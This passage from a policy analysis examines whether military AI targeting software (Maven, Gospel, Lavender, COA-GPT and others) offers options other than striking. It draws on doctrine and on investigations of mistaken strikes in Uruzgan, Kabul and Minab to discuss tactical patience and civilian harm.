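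Wolf discusses checks on who or what a target is, not whether a screen should list non-strike options. His argument extends fairly naturally to such options, because the choice of what to list may also affect how many civilians an army attacks by mistake. Adding a line such as "watch A for six hours, drone available" is easy, although the resulting delays could be a greater burden. If an army's own exercises showed that the line prevented mistaken strikes and let few targets escape, the army would struggle to claim that it had done everything feasible without it. Until someone runs such exercises, the claim that the law requires the line is weak.

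An army could defend its software by pointing to its overall record. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reasoned that a few failures do not prove that precautions are generally inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. To use that defence, an army would need to know how many of its strikes were mistakes and how often its officers took a second look before approving a strike.

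## Military doctrine and the options that fielded software displays

Under American and NATO doctrine, planners should do more than the law of armed conflict requires. They should start from what the commander wants to achieve, consider means other than bombs and, when planning an operation, offer several different ways of carrying it out. By the time an officer sees a list of strikes, other people may already have weighed the alternatives, or that step may have been skipped.

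Doctrine is a military's published guidance to its own staff. In the 2018 edition of their targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to follow it unless circumstances were exceptional. According to the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine has been official advice since January 2019, and the commander's judgement comes first. Only people with a military log-in can see the full list of publications, so outsiders can't be sure that the 2018 text is still current.

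### From objectives to targets

The Joint Chiefs want staff to choose targets by what engaging them would achieve, "rather than simply servicing a list of targets". Suppose the commander's objective is to stop rockets landing on a town. Staff first work out which changes, or "effects", would achieve that. For example, the rocket crew might be unable to launch, stop receiving orders or decide not to fire. Staff then look for people, objects and places through which they could produce each effect, such as the launcher or the radio link, and only then choose how to engage them.

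Narrowing the wording of a task removes options. Troops could protect the town by jamming the crew's radio, seizing its rockets or bombing site A. If the officer is ordered to "destroy site A", jamming the radio would not carry out the order.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) follows the same order. The commander has to link each category of target approved by the North Atlantic Council to the outcome of the whole operation. Staff later assess whether the force is achieving its objectives, which they can't determine by counting destroyed buildings. The US Joint Chiefs also note that some operations don't need joint targeting.

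### Means other than bombs

American staff match a means to a target by looking for the target's weak points, listing the capabilities that could exploit them, discarding infeasible pairings and estimating the consequences of the rest. If site A's weak points included its roof and its radio link, staff would compare a bomb with a jammer before anyone ranked a strike on A against a strike on B.

The Joint Chiefs tell staff not to exclude any useful capability arbitrarily, and not to reserve nonlethal means for targets that commanders are not allowed to bomb. NATO defines engaging a target as acting to "deter, damage or neutralize it", so jamming a radio can count as an engagement.

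Nonlethal means often support a strike instead of replacing it. The Joint Chiefs give an example from Afghanistan in September 2003, when an American-led task force tracked a group of fighters in the Sami Ghar mountains. Radio broadcasts and posters warned civilians to stay away, which may have saved lives. A gunship then killed eight fighters, and other teams followed with aid and medical care.

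American doctrine treats watching a site mainly as tracking, a step on the way to an engagement. It comes closest to treating it as an alternative when the Joint Chiefs ask commanders to consider what intelligence they would gain or lose by engaging a target. For example, a crew that leads analysts to its supplier may be more useful alive and unaware that it is being watched. Software that followed the doctrine on nonlethal means could therefore list a bomb, a jammer and a leaflet drop for every site and still omit "watch A for six more hours".

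An officer may also have good reasons to reject the jammer. The Joint Chiefs warn that nonlethal effects can take days, weeks or months to assess, and that disabling an enemy's phone masts could cut off friendly forces that use the same network. NATO adds that an information campaign can set off deadly riots.

Practice may also lag behind doctrine. Salas, then a serving American major, wrote in *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (2017) that targeting methods had not caught up with the capabilities available, because the joint force had historically concentrated on physical effects.

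### Several plans, and some written to lose

Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018) treats targeting as a subset of planning, and planning has stricter rules about offering alternatives. In 2017 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* began requiring combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region, to give the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs multiple feasible options for their decisions. NDU Press (2017) reported that reviewers had found that the earlier doctrine left a gap in the advice and options reaching national leaders.

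Each option at this level is a course of action. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires a course of action to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in what it would sacrifice, suitable for the task and its purpose, distinguishable from the others, and complete.

Strikes on sites A, B and C are not three courses of action in this sense, because each deals with one site and all three might be part of a single plan. Distinguishable alternatives would be to block the road used to bring in the rockets, or to move air defences to the town and leave the sites alone for now.

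Staff can prepare several plans, as the rule requires, and still give the commander no real choice. They write the plan they prefer, then add one or two that they expect the commander to reject, which military planners call throwaway courses of action. Henry Kissinger, in his memoir *White House Years* (1979), recalled joking that officials liked to offer a president nuclear war, the present policy or surrender. The distinguishability test rules out a near copy of another plan, but not a very different plan that is obviously bad.

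An option labeled only "wait" and listed below three detailed strikes would also be a throwaway option. To be feasible and complete, it would need a drone and a schedule of checks, like the one in the monitoring plan for prostate cancer.

The test of suitability can work against restraint, because it depends on how the task is worded. Watching A fails the test if the task is to destroy A, but may pass if the task is to stop the rockets without killing the neighbours. If software takes its task from the officer's request, the wording of that request will limit its options in the same way.

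These rules apply to staff planning an operation. They do not require an officer who spots a launcher to compare three plans before responding.

### What a target list has already settled

Armed forces keep several target lists, and how much remains open depends on which one is on the screen. NATO uses these:

| What the officer is looking at | What others have already decided | What is still open |
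|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | That the site is worth investigating | Whether it is a valid target, and everything after that |
| Joint target list | That the site is a valid target under the law and the commander's guidance | Whether to engage it, how and when |
| Joint prioritized target list | That subordinate commands should engage it | Details of the mission, and whether new facts require a halt |
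| A site found during operations, on no list | General rules and priorities | Nearly everything, possibly within minutes |

NATO calls the third list a "formal order" to engage the targets on it. An officer who leaves target A on that list alone has to explain why the order no longer fits the facts. The officer can still do nothing, but that is no longer an equal alternative to striking. If A is only a candidate, ignoring it needs much less explanation. Software that showed both kinds of entry in the same format would hide this difference.

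If the American air force or another component can't produce the effect it wants, its commander may look for a different means or leave the objective unmet for now. Commanders, not the officer at the screen, can choose these alternatives to the listed strikes.

Taking a target off the list can also have consequences that the officer doesn't see. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make the rest of the list ineffective. If planners want to cut a supply route that crosses three bridges side by side, sparing one bridge could make it pointless to bomb the other two. A "reject" button should ideally show when removing a target would undermine the other strikes, and when the other strikes have already made that target unnecessary.

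In an appendix on targeting automation, the Joint Chiefs define it as decision-support technology, encourage commanders to automate steps where they can, and warn staff not to rely on the software for expertise. They worry most about data that change quickly, such as the weather, because the user may not know that a figure is out of date. The appendix describes software that pairs targets with weapons to use as few forces as possible. It does not require displays to include nonlethal means, longer observation or the option of leaving a target alone.

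### What outsiders know about Maven

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, is the best-documented American example. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the system's first test with the army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2020 did not go especially well, but that by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026.

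Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike sites in blue. A targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Signing off may only have meant agreeing with the software's identification of an object, so the figures don't show how long anyone thought about whether to attack.

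Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use Maven as their model for a wider class of software and describe what such a system might offer different users. For an officer directing a corps's artillery, it would report threats, rank them and suggest which units could best attack them. For the head of a combatant command, it would point out unusual enemy behaviour and suggest ways to mitigate the risk or deter the enemy. They therefore mention non-strike responses for the senior commander but not for the officer choosing targets. Their examples are brief and do not record actual screens, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that secrecy limits what they know about systems in use.

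They also describe users who build their own displays and rearrange the steps of their work. There may be no standard Maven screen, and one headquarters could add "watch for six hours" while another left it out. This is encouraging, since a commander might not have to wait for a new version of the software to add an option. But a single screenshot or officer's account is therefore weak evidence of what other users see.

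The steps that software automates after a decision could matter as much as the options it lists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include automatically writing and sending orders among the functions of such systems. If one click sends a complete strike order, but watching the target means telephoning another unit to ask for a drone, the strike takes less effort even when both options are on the screen. Automating the drone request too would remove that difference.

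Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a public demonstration in 2025 of other Palantir software, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The software always checks the official list of protected sites. The customer chooses the other sources, the search radius and how many times to run the check. AI can also search photographs, videos and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, which an officer then confirms or rejects.

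A warning that a school is nearby gives the officer a reason to hold fire. Medical students ordered more brain scans after reading a list of serious illnesses, which suggests that such a warning could also lead the officer to look more closely. But the warning is still information about the strike. It is unclear from the magazine's account whether the software also offers a way to respond, such as waiting until the school closes.

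### What outsiders know about Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system mainly recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people. The evidence about both systems is more contested, and much of it comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

In November 2023, the Israeli military described Gospel as a tool that extracts intelligence quickly and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who is supposed to reach the same conclusion independently. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in an interview that year that an AI-assisted targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. He said the military had attacked half of the 100, but his figures don't show whether officers decided to spare the other half or ran out of time and aircraft.

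Intelligence sources told *+972 Magazine* that target files gave the number of civilians an attack was likely to kill. An officer with such a file can see part of the harm a strike would do. The magazine's sources did not mention an estimate of the harm that waiting would cause or prevent.

For its later report on Lavender, the magazine interviewed six intelligence officers. They said that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since hurried analysts may skip a check that the rules require.

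| | Maven | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public evidence | Officials, researchers and reporters | Official statements and anonymous sources | Anonymous sources, disputed by the military |
| What the user reportedly sees | A map with possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike sites | A recommended structure to attack | A person with a rating |
| What gets paired with the target | Units that could attack it | An estimate of civilian deaths | The person's home, through a separate alert system |
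| Non-strike response reported beside a target | None | None | None |

The last row is weak evidence that the screens omit such responses. Officials choose what to reveal, companies demonstrate what they want to sell, and critics inside an army describe what troubled them. None has much reason to mention a routine menu item such as "continue observation". Most of the screens are secret, and so are the other tools officers may have open beside them.

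### Speed and the war with Iran

The 2026 American campaign against Iran shows the scale at which armed forces now use this software. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in roughly a month. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it, commanders say*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that they had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

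Officers working in parallel could spend more than 86 seconds on each target, even at a thousand targets a day. If 21 were on duty at any one time, each target could have half an hour of one officer's attention. Staff had probably studied many of the sites long before the war, but, as the strike on a school in Minab showed, a site studied earlier may no longer be military on the day of the attack.

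The pace of targeting limits how often officers can choose to watch a site. Observing 1,000 sites for six hours each would take 6,000 hours of drone time, which would require 250 drones over their targets around the clock for a full day. Many sites, such as air-defence radars, would need much less observation. A useful display would still have to help officers decide which sites most deserve a second look, rather than put a "watch" button beside every entry, because there aren't enough drones to watch them all.

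Part of the argument for speed is that faster processing can provide better information. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had collected far more intelligence than their analysts could process. Software that processed all of it might find the family living at site A as well as the launcher parked beside it.

Acting quickly can also keep forces from missing an opportunity. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had caused American forces to miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. In 2015, planners also told him that approval for a single target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Deptula doubts that tools designed to spare civilians would be much use in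 a war with China over Taiwan, in which he expects thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians.

His argument is strongest for an invasion fleet at sea. Few people would doubt what the ships were, and waiting could be disastrous, so there would be good reason to strike at once. The argument is weaker for a building in a town. A Pentagon official who spoke anonymously to the same magazine said that using speed to gain an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, likewise sees a tension between acting quickly and checking thoroughly who is nearby.

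A faster process can still leave time to think about alternatives. If software prepares a strike in ten minutes instead of three hours, a commander can spend the time saved on watching the site or on preparing more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that software could greatly shorten the 72 hours that American staff take to plan a day's air missions. The commander decides how to use the hours saved, but pressure for results favours more strikes.

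Some of that pressure may come from running out of listed targets. According to a *Washington Post* investigation that Spink cited to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Israeli military exhausted the target list for Gaza that it had compiled over years, then used AI tools to generate new targets and maintain the pace of its strikes. In July 2026, a news report described the American list for Iran as mostly exhausted too. Under a doctrine that puts objectives first, the end of a list is a good time to ask whether more strikes would achieve anything, but software that can refill the list within hours makes that question easier to skip.

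A case from 2010 supports the view that trained people think of alternatives without being shown them. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was leading two F-16s above an American convoy in Afghanistan when gunmen in a town opened fire on it from several directions. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from. The fire did not seem to be hurting anyone and a gunship was close by, so he and his wingman held back to protect civilians in the town. The gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

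Cantwell thought of waiting without needing a menu to list it. But he could see the convoy and the town, knew that better help was on its way, and had one decision to make rather than a queue of them. An officer whose screen shows only a score for site A has less to go on. Cantwell's story may also be unrepresentative, because a pilot would remember and tell a story like his, while pilots who never thought of waiting would have no such story.

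### Software that writes whole plans

Some newer systems produce courses of action instead of lists of targets. In principle, they could list guarding the town or jamming the crew as easily as bombing site A.

Palantir showed a version of this in an April 2023 video about its AIP software. An operator learns of enemy equipment nearby, sends a drone for a closer look and asks a chatbot for three courses of action to target it. The software suggests an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team with anti-tank missiles. It also helps plan the jamming of enemy communications for the ground team's mission. The software could evidently arrange both observation and jamming, but only as preparation for the attack, not as alternatives to it.

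Researchers at the US Army's research laboratory built a prototype called COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich described in a 2024 paper. Its language model takes a description of the mission and the terrain, writes a plan within seconds and revises it when a commander comments in ordinary language. The researchers tested it in a military scenario built in the video game *StarCraft II*, in which the force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The force could not complete this mission without attacking, so the test could show how well the software plans an attack but not whether it would ever recommend against one.

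The Air Force's DASH experiments had a similar limit when they used software to suggest ways to destroy a target that someone had already chosen. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI that began in 2025, is meant to help combatant commands plan whole campaigns. Such planning leaves more room for deterrence or delay, but public descriptions don't show how often Thunderforge's plans include them.

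| Prototype | What it was asked for | Could a plan without an attack have been a good answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's AIP video | Three ways to target enemy equipment | No |
| COA-GPT | A plan to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective | No |
| DASH 2 | Ways to destroy an identified target | No |
| Thunderforge | Plans for a campaign | Yes, depending on the objective |

An inexpensive test would be to give one of these systems the same situation with two different tasks: destroy site A, or stop rockets from A reaching the town while keeping civilian deaths as low as possible. If the system listed watching, jamming and warnings only for the second task, rewording the request would help more than adding another button. If it listed them for neither, the fault would lie in what the developers had taught the software to propose.

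## Investigations of strikes that longer observation might have averted

Public descriptions of targeting software seldom show what an officer considered before a real attack. Official investigations of mistaken strikes sometimes do, because investigators can replay the video, read the messages and question the people involved. Some investigators found that nothing had forced the attackers to fire when they did.

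These strikes lacked what armed forces call tactical patience, which means holding fire to watch for longer or let a situation develop when no immediate threat compels a strike. A man digging beside a road that convoys use may be planting a bomb or clearing a ditch, and ten more minutes of watching may show which.

### Orders to wait in Afghanistan

Tactical patience became a concern for American and NATO commanders in Afghanistan, where their enemies wore no uniform and hid among civilians. The NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) tried to reduce civilian deaths through orders called tactical directives. General Dan McNeill issued the first in 2007, and General David McKiernan issued several more. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, worked on many of the military's own studies of civilian casualties. In *Improving Lethal Action* (2014), he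 judges that these early directives had a negligible effect.

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds, according to AOAV's *Air Power in Afghanistan* (2014). Lewis says McChrystal's text differed little from the earlier ones, but commanders at every level pressed it much harder. He credits the biggest improvement to General David Petraeus's 2010 version, which drew on studies of past incidents. The extracts that ISAF made public required the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. They forbade the strike if the commander couldn't assess the risk to civilians, except under two secret conditions concerning danger to troops. An officer who didn't know who was in a building therefore usually had to keep watching it or not strike.

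In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the US Joint Staff, Lewis writes that commanders encouraged tactical patience by emphasising the problem of civilian casualties, and that American units practised it before they deployed. But some guidance inadvertently took away nonlethal options, so guidance can limit an officer's choices as well as software.

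### What the casualty studies measured

Lewis and his colleagues reconstructed each incident to work out who knew what and when, then looked for common causes. A 2011 study covered several hundred incidents. According to Lawfare, experts examined more than 2,000 incidents in total, and half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which attackers mistook civilians for fighters. Most of the others harmed people near a genuine target.

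The studies recommend what military writers call tactical alternatives, meaning other ways of dealing with the same suspected threat. Troops can fire a warning flare, use a better scope to tell a long-handled tool from a rifle, or watch a place long enough to learn its daily routine. The published summaries list waiting as a remedy but don't count the incidents in which it was feasible, so they can't show how many deaths waiting alone would have prevented.

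Civilian deaths fell while the directives were in force. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, and that deaths caused by ISAF had fallen by 69 per cent by 2012. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* also found that civilian casualties fell overall between 2010 and 2013, but the pattern differed between air power and ground operations.

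Lewis wrote in 2013 that the available data showed no apparent harm to missions and no increase in friendly casualties. War on the Rocks reports that the rate at which troops died in ground engagements fell by 7 per cent between 2006 and 2012. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* describes a report that found no empirical evidence that protecting civilians had put American forces at great risk. These findings are reassuring, but they don't isolate the effect of waiting, because tens of thousands of extra American troops arrived during the same years and Afghan forces took over more of the fighting.

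Restraint may also have protected troops. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) examined whether harm to civilians led to more insurgent violence. According to The World (2013), the Afghan data covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and each incident that harmed civilians led to an average of six more clashes with insurgents. If that estimate is right, a mistaken strike that harms civilians also endangers soldiers who had no part in the decision.

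Lewis's figures for American operations in Pakistan and Yemen are less encouraging. Using public records for 2012 to 2014, he compared how often operations succeeded against senior leaders, and how often they killed civilians, with the year before. Of the six comparisons, only one, Pakistan in 2013, showed an improvement on both measures. In three, one measure improved and the other got worse, and in the other two both got worse. Many things besides patience affected these numbers, but they don't support a general rule that civilians can be protected without making operations less effective.

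Human Rights Watch found in 2008 that unplanned strikes caused the vast majority of known civilian casualties from air strikes in Afghanistan. Ground troops under attack often called for these strikes, and waiting is hardest for them because they may not have ten minutes. But forces sometimes claim self-defence when the supposed attackers are still far away, as they did in Uruzgan.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

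An American Special Forces team landed in Uruzgan province before dawn with Afghan soldiers and police, planning to search the area in daylight. While the team waited, it received intelligence that fighters were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone then saw two vehicles driving towards the team. No software ranked the vehicles as targets. The timeline, including its last column, follows Lewis's reconstruction.

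| Stage | What happened | Could the Americans have waited? | Did anyone propose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting | The drone crew assumed that the vehicles belonged to the attackers | Yes | They kept watching |
| The next three and a half hours | The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped for prayers, gained a third vehicle and ended up about 12 km from the team | Yes | They kept watching |
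| During the same hours | Imagery analysts reported children and said that the vehicles seemed to be leaving | Yes | No, but both reports were reasons to wait |
| Call for a strike | New intelligence hinted at an ambush, and the team called in helicopters | Yes | No |
| During the attack | The helicopter pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women | Yes, before firing again | The pilots stopped firing |

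The attack killed 15 or 16 people by one American count and 23 by the count of elders from the victims' villages. The official investigation found "no urgent need to engage the vehicles". The American rules let troops treat a threat as imminent even when it wasn't immediate, and the team relied on that rule to attack a convoy that was miles and hours away.

The team could have had the drone follow the convoy until it turned towards them or drove home. This would have taken little extra effort, since the Predator was already overhead. But the Americans had already waited for three and a half hours, so they can't simply have forgotten that waiting was an option. Much of what they learned in that time never reached the people who made the decision.

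The analysts worked at a different base from the drone crew and couldn't speak to the team. They typed their reports into a chat system that the team's headquarters in Kandahar could read but the team could not. The crew passed the reports on by voice and changed them. The analysts had reported children, whom they also described as "adolescents", but the crew called them "teenagers" and later "military aged males". The analysts thought the convoy was leaving, while the crew told the team that it might be trying to outflank them. The helicopter pilots heard about weapons and men, but not about children.

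Lewis still lists a lack of tactical patience among the causes, because the crew sounded eager to attack. One crew member said the pickup would make "a beautiful target". Another hour of observation might not have saved the convoy if the same crew had relayed the same reports, unless the vehicles had clearly driven away.

Lewis also cites an analysis of military data from Afghanistan in which drone attacks were ten times as likely as attacks by manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Poor training in tactical patience was one of the common causes. The comparison is imperfect because drones and manned aircraft may attack different kinds of target. But drone crews evidently don't always make good use of the hours their aircraft can spend circling.

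### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces were leaving the country and expected another attack, possibly by car. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Most of the public timeline comes from generals' briefings and reporters who retraced Ahmadi's day.

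| Stage | What happened | Could the Americans have waited? | Did anyone propose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Drones began following the car after it stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State | Yes | They kept watching |
| Working day | Ahmadi drove colleagues around and loaded water containers, which observers apparently took for explosives | Yes | They kept watching, but no public account mentions an attempt to find out who he was |
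| Shortly before 5 p.m. | He parked in the courtyard of his home, a few kilometres from the airport | Yes, at the risk that the car was a bomb | Not in any public account |
| About two minutes before launch | A child was visible on the video | Yes | Nobody reported the child |
| After launch | The CIA warned that civilians were probably there, according to CNN | No | The warning came too late |

The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law and attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

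Here the watchers mistook an aid worker for a bomber and missed the children, and these two mistakes need different remedies. More video of the same kind might not have corrected the first, because either an aid worker or a bomber might collect passengers and load heavy containers. Eight hours of ambiguous driving could even have made the watchers more confident, as ambiguous evidence did in the experiments with college majors. The procedures Said recommended to counter confirmation bias could include assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view. A phone call to Ahmadi's employer might have revealed more than another hour of video, but someone would first have had to consider that he might have an employer.

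Watching the courtyard for a few more minutes could well have exposed the second mistake, and a wider or sharper view might have too. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) says the military did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role.

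The case for waiting is weaker here than in Uruzgan. If the car had been a bomb, it could have reached the crowds at the airport within minutes. In Atkinson and colleagues' model, such a threat justifies acting on less evidence. Still, Lewis thinks the similarities between the two cases are not a coincidence. He told PBS that the military's process has systemic problems and that the same patterns appear "again and again".

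### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike involved a planned target and AI-enabled software.

Reports differ on how many people the Iranian school strike killed. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gives at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a range of 150 to 175 from different reports and says at least 123 were children.

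The Pentagon has investigated the Minab school strike but has not published its findings. Bloomberg described them in September 2026, based on interviews with officials, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's account. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The main American system of that kind is Maven.

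| Stage | What happened | Could someone have caught the error? | Did anyone raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appeared between the school and the base | Yes, from satellite images | Not known |
| Later years | A playground, sports markings and separate entrances became visible | Yes, from satellite images | Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database did not change |
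| Before the strike | Commanders received warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date | Yes, by checking old entries again | Yes, in general terms |
| Preparing the opening strikes | The database still identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Yes, by comparing the entry with recent images | No public report says that anyone questioned this site |

The third row comes from CNN. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, they knew of an alternative to striking on the existing records and rejected it, rather than overlooking it because a screen didn't list it. However, an officer further down the chain may have seen only a valid-looking entry and never heard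 of the warnings.

The officials cited by Bloomberg make it credible that software contributed to the disaster, but not that a missing option did. The original error was in a record that people maintained. Software can spread such an error quickly, and Erfan says the AI system was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. None of these accounts describes what the screen showed for the school or whether a user could hold the entry for checking. Erfan also mentions cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, which may have left fewer people to insist on checking a target again. According to Lawfare, the department had hired about 166 people for such work under President Biden.

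Outsiders have had little chance to test this account. The investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called on 13 July for the findings to be released. Three days later, CNN reported that, as of early July, military leaders had not ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A defence official told CNN that the investigation was continuing. *Hegseth advisers plan to delay Iran school attack report release* cited a Bloomberg report from the autumn that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold the findings for longer. Chennamkulath's newspaper had reported on 17 September that UN-backed experts cited possible American war crimes in strikes on Iran.

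### Watching longer or checking the record

The Minab strike went ahead without a fresh check of an old record. Satellites had photographed the changes to the site years earlier and some analysts had understood them, so a drone wasn't needed, though one over the playground might have shown the children. Sending a drone can also be risky at the start of a war, while the enemy's air defences still work. Comparing an old record with a recent picture takes far less time and doesn't alert anyone on the ground.

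Striking at night, when the school would have been empty, could have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the record. The planners may have had strong reasons to hit every site on the first morning, when surprise matters most. But a school beside a naval base is a fixed target, and the reports do not explain why the strike on it could not wait.

Software could help with such checks. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) examines how armed forces can use AI to protect civilians, and Marguiles notes its suggestion that AI could give planners more information about civilians' daily routines. At Minab, the military reportedly already had the information but needed to get it from the analysts to the people choosing targets.

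The three cases call for different non-strike options. In Uruzgan, waiting to see where the vehicles went would probably have been enough. In Kabul, the watchers needed a competing explanation of the driver's behaviour and a better view of the courtyard. At Minab, someone needed to ask when the entry was last verified. A "watch for six hours" button would suit Uruzgan best, and might have achieved nothing at Minab if officers trusted the record and had no reason to press it.

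The first two cases also show that people can misjudge when to wait even when they have no target list. Any study of a list's effect therefore needs to measure how often officers make such mistakes without one.

### The delays that nobody investigates

Investigators usually examine strikes that killed the wrong people, so waiting tends to look wise. In the earlier example of 100 sites like A, watching first would have averted all five mistaken strikes. Investigators who studied only those five would reach the same conclusion whether 19 or 90 of the military targets escaped during the wait.

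Hindsight makes the problem worse. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who had learned how a historical conflict ended judged that ending more likely than did people who hadn't. Hindsight may also have made the child in the Kabul video easier for investigators to see. Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss unless one was looking for it, and investigators already knew to look for a child.

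This objection is weaker for Uruzgan and Minab. In Uruzgan, analysts reported children in the convoy before anyone fired, and other analysts noticed the playground at Minab long before the war. Both observations were reasons to look again, and neither depended on knowing the outcome. In Kabul, the reasons to hold fire were less clear at the time and the danger of waiting was greater.

Delay can also do harm, as it may have done in February 1999, when the CIA believed that Osama bin Laden was visiting a hunting camp in the Afghan desert. The American military prepared a missile strike. Satellite images confirmed the camp but didn't show exactly where his quarters were, and they showed an official aircraft from the United Arab Emirates nearby. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), officials worried about killing an Emirati prince or other dignitaries. They held off, and by 12 February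 bin Laden had apparently moved on. The head of the CIA unit that tracked him regarded this as a lost chance to kill him before the attacks of 2001.

The size of that loss is uncertain. Missiles had failed to kill bin Laden the previous August and might have missed again, and his followers might have attacked anyway. Hindsight also affects how this case is judged, because nobody in February 1999 knew what he would do two and a half years later. But a fair account of waiting has to include this case as well as Uruzgan. Lewis recommends that the government count proposed targets that forces did not strike, and separate those spared for lack of intelligence from those spared because of rules such as the ones protecting civilians.

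Delay has also harmed troops. On 8 September 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive, fighters ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers near the village of Ganjgal. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that officers at a distant base refused repeated requests for artillery fire and cited the new rules on civilian casualties. Helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Several Afghans and five Americans died, including one American who died later of his wounds. Military investigators mainly blamed absent and ineffective leaders in the operations centre.

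Tactical patience did not require this delay, since the troops were already under fire. Officers far from the fight risked applying a rule about restraint to a case it was never meant to cover. Petraeus seems to have had that danger in mind in 2010, when he forbade subordinate commanders to tighten his directive without his approval. Targeting software could lead to the same mistake if it displayed a prominent "wait" option in the same way for a suspicious building and for a call for help from troops under attack.

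## What a system cannot learn from strikes alone

Investigators examine a few disasters, but armed forces could also learn from their ordinary strikes, and developers could train targeting software on the results. These data would omit the outcome for every site that officers decided not to attack. Statisticians call such data selective labels, because the outcome (the label) is recorded only when someone makes a particular decision.

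### Bail

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains the difficulty with the example of bail. An American judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. Researchers can later check whether released defendants turned up in court, but nobody can find out whether the jailed ones would have. A similar problem in medicine is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors confirm a disease only in patients they send for a definitive test, so they can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

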